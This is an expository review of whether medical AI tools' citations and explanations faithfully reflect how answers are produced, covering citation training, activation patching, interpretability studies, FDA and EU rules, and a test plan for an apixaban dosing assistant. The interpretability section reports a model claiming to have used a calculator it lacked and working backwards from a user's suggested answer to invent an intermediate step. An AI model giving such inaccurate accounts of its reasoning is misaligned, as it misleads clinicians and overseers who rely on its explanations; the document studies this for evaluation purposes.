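For apixaban, the system would first select the sentence with the rule and the list of three criteria, then write the dose. If the writing step receives only the selected text, no other document can directly influence the wording, but parametric memory still can. The model might recall 2.5 mg, select the sentence that agrees with it, and write the dose it would have written anyway. Selecting evidence first is a promising design for a medical tool, but it needs the substitution test as much as any other design. The tester would change the weight limit before the selection step and check whether the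 dose changes accordingly.

### Training citations on their effect

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a model for citing text that affects what it writes. If *r* is a statement, *C* all the retrieved text and *E* the cited sentences, they calculate two scores:

necessity = ln *p*(*r* given *C*) − ln *p*(*r* given *C* without *E*)

sufficiency = ln *p*(*r* given *E* alone) − ln *p*(*r* given *C*)

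Necessity is high if removing the cited sentences makes the statement much less likely. Sufficiency is high if the cited sentences alone keep it likely. When the researchers add the two scores, the terms with the full text cancel:

reward = ln *p*(*r* given *E* alone) − ln *p*(*r* given *C* without *E*)

If a model has an 85% probability of writing "2.5 mg twice daily" when given only the label's dosing section, and a 30% probability when given everything except that section, citing the section receives a reward of ln(0.85 / 0.30), about 1.04. If the probability is 30% with only the storage passage and 90% with everything except that passage, citing it receives a reward of ln(0.30 / 0.90), about −1.10.

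Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote citations. They had it propose up to ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised its citation score from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model to prefer such citations gave 77.9, and doing both gave 79.1. GPT-4o calculated the score by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the gain is in citation correctness. ContextCite reached at most 68.9 on the same scale, but it isn't necessarily worse at finding causes, which the scale doesn't measure. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, build each document's content into its citation marker. They also report gains in support and correct answers, not in the documents' influence on the answers.

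Choosing among citations doesn't change the statement, so it can't make an answer depend on its sources, but it can point the reader to the text that the statement depends on most. This is a step towards faithful citation. The difficulty is again that the model may already know the answer. If it would write the apixaban dose with 85% probability with or without the dosing section, the reward for citing that section is ln(0.85 / 0.85), or zero, which gives little reason to prefer it to any other passage. A second passage with the same rule also removes the reward for citing either passage alone, though citing both together would then restore it.

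Removal tests also need a control, because removing any text can make an answer worse. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) therefore compares removing the cited evidence with removing the same amount of uncited evidence.

Khan and Bhuyan propose training directly against the planting test by penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute because it needs no LLM judge. But the model might learn only to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, and still state doses from memory rather than from the passage it cites.

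## Evidence from inside the model

A model can reach the same answer by different processes, such as reading the apixaban dose in the label or recalling it from training. The substitution test separates these only when the label and the model's memory conflict. When they agree, as they ordinarily do, a researcher has to examine the model's internal calculations as well as its text.

A language model calculates in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, for example from "60 kg" in the label to the place where the model is about to write the dose. Others, called multi-layer perceptrons, process the information at each token separately. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record the activations or overwrite them partway through the calculation, but it is harder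 to work out what they represent.

### Copying values from one run into another

Activation patching tests what a component does by copying its activations from one run of the model into another. Van Dort and Heuss used it in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to study how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation:

1. The model answers a question with a relevant document in its input. For the capital of Uganda, the document states that it is Kampala. The model cites the document.
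2. The model answers the same question with an irrelevant document of the same structure. The instructions tell it to answer from its own knowledge in such cases, without a citation.
3. The researchers repeat the second run, but overwrite one component's output with its output from the first run.
4. They measure how far this moves the model towards citing.

They take the measurement just after the answer, where the model either opens a citation with a square bracket or ends the sentence with a full stop. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. If *D* is the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop, the result is:

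score = (*D* patched − *D* irrelevant) ÷ (*D* relevant − *D* irrelevant)

If *D* is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5. Patching the component therefore restores half of the difference. The researchers also copied values from the irrelevant run into the relevant one to see which components were necessary for the citation.

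Patching results depend on the measure used. This one compares only two tokens, so it can't always distinguish a component that encourages citing from one that discourages ending the sentence. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results also depend on which pair of inputs the researcher uses and how large a part of the model they copy.

### How a small model decides to cite

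Van Dort and Heuss found no single component that controls citation in Llama. Many attention heads and perceptrons contribute, and citation is easier to break than to create. Corrupting one particular head removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30%. The researchers compare this to a rule with several conditions that must all hold.

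One condition for the citation seems to be that the document and the question share a name. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and later layers pass the result to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both.

Van Dort and Heuss call this a shallow heuristic. Their experiment can't show how shallow it is, because the relevant document named the subject of the question and the irrelevant one was a randomly chosen fact, so a matching name was a good sign of relevance. A harder test would use a document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital. Medical text often names the subject without answering the question. For example, nearly every section of the apixaban label names the drug, including the one on storage. The planting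 tests make a weakness of this kind plausible, because citations sometimes moved to a passage that merely contained the right words.

The researchers had also expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the model's activations at the answer, "Kampala" in this example, but those activations were not among the most decisive. The researchers suggest that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. Nor did they establish whether "Kampala" came from the document or from the model's memory.

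They then tried to repair faulty citations by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying one set by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying another set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations, with a small loss of accuracy. On 6,808 harder questions that require several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some of the failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using brackets.

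These repairs confirm that the components affect citation, but turning the components up makes the model cite more in general. Across the full set of simpler questions, it produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones. If a model had recalled the apixaban dose from training, turning the components up would presumably make it cite the label more often too, without making the citation any more faithful.

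All of this evidence comes from one small model, which mostly answered single-fact questions using a one-sentence document. It would be much harder to match a drug label with an irrelevant text of the same structure.

### A diagnosis the model had not written

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a different method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates Claude's calculations with 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or high blood pressure. For a given prompt, an attribution graph maps which features influenced which others in producing the next word. The researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.

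In their main medical example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When prompted for one other symptom to ask about, Claude answered visual disturbances, and its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

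Features for preeclampsia were active even though the prompt doesn't mention it and Claude had not yet written the word. The graph showed these features feeding into features for the two signs. The pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. Its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis in the graph. This is good evidence that the unwritten diagnosis shaped the question.

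After answering, Claude explained that the presentation "strongly suggests preeclampsia". The experiment indicates that this reason was a real cause of the answer. This is probably the clearest medical example of an after-the-fact explanation that is faithful on its main point.

The evidence is less clear in another of the paper's cases, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude suggests asking about chest pain. It writes that chest pain could indicate an acute heart problem such as a heart attack, which would make the case more urgent. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness activate features for heart failure, as expected. The features for acute coronary disease also push towards "chest pain", but they receive only weak input from the man's symptoms. Even with access to the model's internals, Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude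 was weighing the two diagnoses against each other, or whether the urgency of a heart attack played any part.

### Written reasoning that matches the calculation

The same paper compares Claude's written reasoning with its internal steps on arithmetic, where it is easier to say what a real calculation would look like. Claude's reasoning was faithful when it calculated the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the graph showed it doing so.

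Claude cannot directly work out the cosine of 23,423. In one example, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved its answer for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning arrived at the new one.

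Hint tests show that a suggestion changed the model's answer but was missing from its explanation. The cosine example also shows how the suggestion can produce a false intermediate step that looks like independent work. The graph did not show why Claude used the suggestion, because the method treats the model's attention patterns as fixed.

An explanation can be wrong even without such pressure. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. Internally, it had estimated the sum and separately worked out that the last digit was 5, then combined the two results. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition through different processes, so its explanation need not match the method it used.

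### Readable signals and used signals

Several medical studies from 2026 look for clinical concepts inside open-weight models. Most begin by training a simple classifier to predict something about the patient from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the model, but the model may not be using it.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eleven models using hospital discharge notes. In every model, the researchers found activation patterns for 17 broad disease categories, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. To test whether these patterns affected the models' answers, they strengthened the pattern for the correct category while the model chose among all 17. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen-family models, but by less than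 2 points in the six from Google's Gemma family. In two of the Gemma models, it worked no better than adding a random pattern of the same strength.

The effect also depended on the layer. In one Qwen model, strengthening and weakening the pattern shifted the answer more than ten times as much at the most sensitive layers as at other layers where a classifier could identify the category about equally well. A classifier's success is therefore a poor guide to whether or where the model uses the information.

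When the models wrote their own diagnoses, strengthening the right pattern added one or two correct disease categories per hundred cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also asked a surgical resident and a medical student to compare pairs of answers. The two preferred the answer with the stronger relevant pattern in 56% of comparisons, which could be chance, and in 76% of those where the patterns differed most. These preferences don't directly show whether the explanations were faithful.

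Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked for the point at which medical signals faded before a model gave a multiple-choice answer. As a test of triage, they also trained classifiers to tell from the model's activations whether each of 60 cases might be an emergency. With activations recorded while the model processed the case, the classifiers scored 0.95 to 1.00, where guessing scores 0.5. At the point where the model picks a letter, the score for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.53.

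Some information about urgency must still have been available when Qwen answered, because it chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases. The classifier examined only one layer, through a feature model that failed to reproduce about a third of the activations. The information could have been in the part the feature model missed, or a later layer could have supplied it. In a smaller model, changing the features associated with the answer format altered at most two of the 60 answers. These results don't establish what causes the model's choice, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues planned to use activation patching next.

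In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use internal signals to correct triage errors. They found a 53-point gap between what Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to represent internally and what it did, a result that Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite. Some of the gap came from the software that read the model's answers. A better version raised the share of dangerous cases that the model appeared to catch from 45% to 73%. That would cut the gap roughly in half, but none of the four interventions reliably closed it.

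### What internal evidence can establish

When suppressing a feature changes an answer in the predicted way, as in the preeclampsia case, the researcher learns something that reading the explanation could not show. But failing to find such a feature proves very little. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Even in those cases, they estimate that they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In some of their other experiments, they had to push features far beyond normal levels to get an effect, which suggests other mechanisms were at work.

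Changing one component at a time can also miss causes, just as removing one dosing criterion at a time does. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied a related problem, in which components' effects depend on one another. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched two components together as when they patched each one alone. But in a well-known circuit in GPT-2, changing one attention head typically altered another's effect by less than 3%, so one-at-a-time results aren't always misleading.

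The labels are also a weakness because people choose them. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe a feature active on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", which are different diagnoses. Metzger and colleagues recommend having several reviewers and reporting how often they disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the diagnosis codes that hospital coders had already given each note, but these gave very broad categories.

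A feature that is active on old age, low weight and poor kidney function might represent the criteria for a lower dose of apixaban, or it might represent frailty. A researcher who labelled it "dose criteria" would conclude that the model's explanation was faithful, while one who labelled it "frailty" would conclude that it was not. To find out which label was right, they would have to test the feature on patients who are frail but meet only one criterion.

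None of these studies traced a dose from a retrieved medical document to the answer, which would be necessary to confirm a citation from inside the model. Access is a bigger obstacle for hospitals than cost. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training a feature model for one layer costs roughly $1,000 to $4,000 in computing, plus physicians' time for labelling. Anthropic could study Claude because it owns the model, but outsiders can't record or alter the activations of a closed commercial product. Hospitals can run these experiments on an open-weight model, without knowing whether the results carry over to the product their doctors use, or ask the supplier to run them and rely on its account.

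## Whether checkable sources make faithfulness unnecessary

Faithfulness is hard to measure, and a doctor might reasonably ask why anyone should bother. If an answer comes with a source and the source supports it, the doctor seems to have everything the decision requires. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To act on a recommendation, a clinician needs a good justification for it, not a history of how the model produced it.
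2. The cited sources supply that justification.
3. The clinician can check them.
4. It therefore doesn't matter whether the model's citations and stated reasons are faithful.

This argument is strongest for a dose that can be checked on a drug label. The doctor treating the 83-year-old woman opens section 2.1 of the apixaban label, reads that patients who meet two of three criteria should get 2.5 mg, and compares the criteria with her age, weight and creatinine. This takes about a minute. The prescription is now based on the label and her chart, so the doctor would have no reason to change it after learning that the model had chosen the dose because of her frailty or at random.

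People accept the same standard in other fields. A proof is valid if every step holds, however the mathematician came up with it, and philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies it. On this view, a citation added by a separate search after the model has answered is as good as any other, and better if it leads to a clearer passage. It also implies that developers should spend their money on finding the right passage rather than on working out how the model used it.

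For the label, this is convincing. Each premise gets weaker as the question moves away from a simple lookup.

### The next patient

The first premise is true of a single prescription that the doctor has fully checked. But doctors also use past answers to decide how far to trust the next one. Suppose a model goes by frailty and gets the apixaban dose wrong for one patient in 20. The probability that a doctor who checks *n* answers finds no error is:

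0.95ⁿ

For 20 answers, that is 36%. The doctor might then stop checking because every answer so far was correct, while still misunderstanding how the tool chooses doses. A faithful explanation would have exposed the fault with the first patient, even if her dose was right, because it would have mentioned frailty, which is not one of the label's criteria.

A hospital could find a 5% error rate by testing the model on a thousand patients, without needing explanations, but the result would hold only for patients like those in the test. On a ward for the very old, the frail patients are mostly the ones who are over 80 and light, so a model that relies on frailty could score almost perfectly there. It would do worse in a general clinic, where some patients are frail at 70 and others are robust at 85. Knowing that the model relied on frailty would let the hospital predict this before anyone got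 the wrong dose. That makes a faithful explanation useful to whoever approves the tool, even if a doctor treating one patient doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer.

### Sources that agree

A label is unusual because it is a single official document that settles the question. On many treatment questions, studies disagree. Suppose three trials of a drug found a benefit and seven similar trials did not. A system that recommends the drug and then searches for support may cite only the three. Every citation would be real and correct, but a doctor who opened them all would become more confident in a recommendation that the evidence as a whole contradicts.

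How much a supporting source should raise the doctor's confidence depends on how easily the system could have found one for a wrong answer:

odds after = odds before × (chance of finding support if the answer is right ÷ chance of finding support if it is wrong)

The way a citation was chosen affects its value as evidence, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a neutral search finds support for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a supporting source raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. A search through millions of articles for text that agrees with the answer might find support for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and the same source would then raise the chance only to 83%. The first and second premises therefore conflict, because some of the history matters if the sources are to supply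 the justification.

Faithful citations would not fully solve the problem of one-sided evidence. If a search finds three one-sided trials and misses the other seven, the citations can accurately show which trials influenced the model and still omit most of the evidence. The better remedy is to search for contrary evidence as well.

The diabetes system that Mannocci and colleagues built hides the language model's explanation whenever its diagnosis differs from the random forest's, so that the random forest takes priority. A doctor who knows about this rule could treat a missing explanation as a warning, but one who doesn't will only see the two models agree.

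### The step that no document contains

Sources also may not settle how a rule applies to an individual patient. For example, an 83-year-old woman might weigh 64 kg and have a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL on Monday and 1.4 on Thursday. She meets the age criterion, so her dose depends on which creatinine reading is used, and the dosing rule gives only the limit. A model might reply that she was dehydrated on Monday, so the doctor should use Thursday's reading. The doctor can't look this up on the label but can still judge whether it is a good reason, even without knowing whether the model used it.

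Judging the reason is harder when an answer depends on weighing many things. For example, a doctor might ask whether a man with atrial fibrillation should take an anticoagulant when he keeps falling and has recently had a bleeding ulcer. A model can correctly cite one paper on his risk of stroke and another on his risk of bleeding, then write that the first risk outweighs the second. The doctor can open both papers, but neither contains the comparison. If a remark in the referral letter decided the answer, the doctor would be relying on a comparison that the model didn't use to reach it. A doctor who makes the comparison independently avoids this problem but gets less help from the tool.

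### Whether anyone opens the source

The third premise is that clinicians can check the sources, but they may not do so. Checking also becomes less rewarding as tools improve. If 2% of answers contain an error and each check takes a minute, a doctor spends 50 minutes on average to find one error. At an error rate of 0.2%, finding one takes more than eight hours.

Members of the public rarely open the links in AI answers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. But these were searches of every kind, and a doctor about to prescribe an anticoagulant has far more reason to click.

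Reading the source may not be enough either. In the 2026 study of false reliance, physicians sometimes abandoned correct answers despite looking at citations.

Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with a diagnosis from an image-reading program. Without the program, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased version lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers also highlighted parts of the X-ray as an explanation, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the gap between the two declines could easily be chance. The result may not apply to language models, because these explanations were pictures rather than prose with references.

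This is also a problem for defenders of faithfulness. Highlights on irrelevant parts of an image should have revealed the bias, but they made little difference. If doctors don't examine a tool's explanations, making those explanations faithful won't help them directly. Faithful explanations would still help the people who test tools for hospitals, whose job is to examine them.

### Ratings by physicians and laypeople

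Patients are in a weaker position than doctors because few of them can tell a good medical answer from a poor one. To compare the two groups, Afolabi and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions and had three models write a short answer to each. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
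|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians** | | | |
| Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| **Laypeople** | | | |
| Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

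The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and even larger ones in completeness. Laypeople trusted all three models about equally, with only 0.15 points between the highest and lowest. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that laypeople rated the models as comparably good. This is right about trust, but laypeople found ChatGPT-5's answers much easier to act on and Gemini's the easiest to understand. Physicians considered Gemini's answers the least complete.

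The paper describes the physicians' scores as measures of faithfulness, but the physicians read only the answers, so they were rating quality and plausibility. Their scores also differed little between models on logical consistency, the scale closest to the reasoning.

For individual questions, laypeople's trust rose with the physicians' accuracy scores for Gemini (correlation 0.47) but barely for Claude (0.12) or ChatGPT-5 (0.03). Each panel's average ratings were only moderately reliable, at 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for laypeople. Even if the two groups' underlying judgments were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between their ratings would be only about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.5. Gemini's correlation is therefore close to the highest that could be expected, and the low correlations for Claude and ChatGPT-5 are imprecise because there were only 30 questions per model.

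The laypeople were also young, averaging about 25, and most had a degree or were studying for one. The experiment did not test citations, so it can't show whether links would have helped them tell the models apart. It does suggest that a patient's trust is a poor guide to accuracy, so patients depend more on sources they are less able to interpret.

### Tasks for which the argument holds

| Task | Are checkable sources enough? |
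|---|---|
| Looking up a dose or a limit on a current label | Yes, if the doctor opens the label |
| Applying the label's criteria to a patient | Yes, if the doctor repeats the count |
| Summarising the research on a treatment | Only if the search also looked for contrary evidence |
| Weighing treatments for a patient with several illnesses | No, because no source contains the weighing |
| Urgent triage | No, because there is rarely time to check |
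| Answering a patient's question | Only if the patient can understand the source and apply it |

Many everyday questions belong in the first two rows. A physician can rely on the argument when looking up a drug dose, but not when asking for a second opinion on a tricky case.

Even a lookup can contain an error that the cited passage doesn't reveal, such as leaving out a drug's interaction with ketoconazole. The omission would remain even if the citation were faithful. For lookups, spending money on completeness therefore probably helps patients more than spending it on faithfulness.

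### What US law asks for

US law contains something close to the argument from checkable sources. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It is not intended to analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It is intended to display or analyse medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
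3. It is intended to support health professionals or give them recommendations.
4. It is intended to let those professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails one of these conditions isn't illegal, but it remains a device under the FDA's authority.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets the conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) dates the current revision to 6 January 2026 and its reissue to 29 January. The previous final version was from 2022.

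The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the patient data the software uses and describing in plain language how the algorithm works and how they validated it. The output should identify missing data, and the doctor should have access to the sources. The FDA also wants recommendations to be based on inputs that include all material information, and a one-sided selection of trials arguably leaves some out.

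The apixaban lookup closely resembles one of the FDA's examples of software that can fall outside device regulation. That example is a program that recommends how to use a prescription drug, in line with its current label. The agency advises developers to display the source and give users a way to get current information, such as a link to DailyMed, a public database of drug labels. A reply that gives a single dose instead of a list of options may fail the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

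One example in the FDA's guidance comes close to requiring faithfulness. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails the fourth condition partly because doctors cannot learn the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". Taken literally, this wording means a list of plausible variables that had no influence would not be enough.

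But the FDA does not ask developers to test whether the variables on the screen are the ones that affected the output. Conventional software rarely needs such a test, because a program that counts dosing criteria can display the rule it runs. A language model, however, can write "she meets two of the three criteria" without having counted them. In its guidance, the FDA seems to assume that an explanation of the logic will be true, and it doesn't address explanations that a model generates.

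The FDA does not accept the third premise when time is short. In its view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a problem the software didn't flag. The law firm Covington's commentary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the agency still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

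The exemption covers only software for professionals. According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device, and other FDA policies determine how the agency treats it. Adding links, however good, therefore does not qualify a patient-facing tool for the exemption.

### What EU law asks for

The EU AI Act's main transparency duty, Article 13, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Mannocci and colleagues describe the Act as requiring "clear, understandable, and verifiable explanations", but Article 13's wording is weaker and doesn't require an explanation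 with every answer.

These rules will apply to a medical device that uses AI if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, because such a device counts as high-risk. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing estimates that this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, including decision-support software. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted lawmakers to apply the requirements through device law alone, and its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes the industry's disappointment.

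The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing AI systems were running late. Article 13 now takes effect on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under EU product law, which includes medical devices

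The requirements could still become lighter. The amendment lets the European Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

Some patients will also have a right to an explanation, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out. This right covers people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

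This right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which includes tools for emergency triage, but an ordinary dosing tool wouldn't qualify. The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026 under Article 113, but it probably has little practical force until December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply.

Neither article explicitly requires a developer or hospital to test whether the stated reasons produced the output. Suppose a triage tool gives a patient low priority and lists three symptoms as its reasons, and a nurse accepts the result. The hospital could explain that the tool suggested the priority, that the nurse reviewed it, and that those three symptoms were the main considerations. If the tool's list was unfaithful, the hospital would be giving the patient a false account in good faith. The patient could argue that this explanation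 isn't "meaningful", as Article 86 requires, and a court might agree, but the wording is unclear on this point.

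## How to test faithfulness in a health application

Neither US nor EU law tells a developer how to check that an explanation is true, and medical research offers few examples to copy. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of RAG systems in health care that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026. They counted how many studies evaluated each of these things:

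| What researchers evaluated | Studies | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with people as raters | 94 | 60% |
| The search, separately from the answer | 47 | 30% |
| Safety | 45 | 29% |
| Whether the retrieved text supports the answer | 41 | 26% |
| Whether cited sources exist and support the answer | 12 | 8% |
| How the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 | 6% |

None of the review's categories covers where an answer came from. Its "grounding and faithfulness" category consists of checks on whether sources support the answer. Zhao and colleagues mention that a correct citation may be a post-rationalisation, but they did not record whether any of the 157 studies tested for this. Some may have, though such tests are probably rare. Most of the studies (89%) took place entirely offline, and only three covered a system in routine use.

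*MedAgent-R1*, which appeared after the review's search ended, includes a test of this kind. Researchers replaced the evidence their models had retrieved with irrelevant text. The accuracy of a model trained only to give correct answers fell by 5.18 points, from 74.56% to 69.38%. The accuracy of a version with extra training to rely on its evidence fell by 16.62 points. The paper concludes that the first model retrieves evidence it does not use. But the small drop shows only that this model could answer most questions without the evidence. It may still have used the evidence when it had it.

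### A plan for an apixaban assistant

Suppose a hospital wants to test an assistant that reads a patient's notes, searches drug labels and local protocols, and recommends a dose of apixaban with reasons and citations. Most elements of the plan in this section come from published experiments, but no published study appears to have combined them on a medical product, so nobody knows how well the combination works.

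The tester should begin by writing down the claim under test, because "the assistant is faithful" is too vague to fail. The claim could have three parts:

- The dose follows from the patient facts that the explanation gives as reasons.
- Nothing that the explanation leaves out changes the dose.
- The dosing rule comes from the passage that the answer cites.

It should also state its scope, such as adults with atrial fibrillation, the US label, creatinine in mg/dL, and one version of the model and the document collection. Khan and Bhuyan fixed their main outcome and comparisons in writing before they scored anything, which stops researchers from picking whichever measure looks best afterwards. A hospital could also put its pass mark in writing before scoring.

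The cases should come from real records with identifying details removed. Of the 49 studies in the review that used real patient data, only 33 reported removing such details, and 23 reported ethics approval or an exemption from it.

A simple random sample would be inefficient. According to *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion*, only 4.7% of the apixaban group in ARISTOTLE, the main trial of the drug for atrial fibrillation, received the lower dose under the two-of-three rule. If the hospital's patients were similar, 100 random cases would include about five who qualify for the lower dose. The tester should include many patients who meet exactly one or exactly two criteria, since a single mistake changes the dose for them. The failure rate in this sample will probably be higher than the rate on the wards, unless the tester reweights the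 results to match the hospital's usual mix of patients.

A pharmacist should work out each patient's dose from the FDA label, because the prescribed dose in the record may be wrong and can't serve as the right answer. The same paper describes unjustified use of the lower dose as common, and cites research that associates it with up to five times the risk of stroke. Hospital audits such as *Prevalence of Potentially Inappropriate Apixaban Prescribing Within a Single‐Centre Tertiary Hospital* have also examined inappropriate apixaban prescribing.

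### Changing the patient

The tester then prepares several versions of each case. For the 83-year-old woman who weighs 57 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, they might include these:

| Change | Expected dose | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None, repeated | 2.5 mg | How often the answer changes by chance |
| Weight 75 kg | 5 mg | Whether her weight affects the dose |
| Weight 61 kg | 5 mg | Whether the assistant applies the exact limit |
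| Weight 75 kg and creatinine 1.7 | 2.5 mg | Whether the stated reasons change with the facts |
| Notes add "takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily" | 2.5 mg | Whether a cue changes the dose |
| Notes add that she used to teach music | 2.5 mg | Whether any edit at all changes the dose |
| Weight limit in the retrieved label is 50 kg | 5 mg | Whether the rule comes from the label |

Raising both the patient's weight and her creatinine leaves the dose at 2.5 mg, but the reason changes from age and weight to age and creatinine. An assistant that always gives the same explanation would get this dose right but explain it incorrectly.

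For patients who meet all three criteria, the test needs to change two criteria at once, because changing only one would leave the dose the same. Afolabi et al. and Matton et al. changed one thing at a time, and both suggest that future studies change several together.

Weights just above the limit are worth including because models tend to apply rules beyond their limits. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on questions in which a patient's details had changed. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved only 48.3% of linked pairs of questions. Medical training raised MedGemma's share from 5.6% to 23.6%. Specialised medical models often identified a plausible risk but applied it beyond its threshold, which with apixaban would mean giving 2.5 mg to the woman at 61 kg. These scores measure only the answers, so the tester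 also has to compare the answers with the stated reasons.

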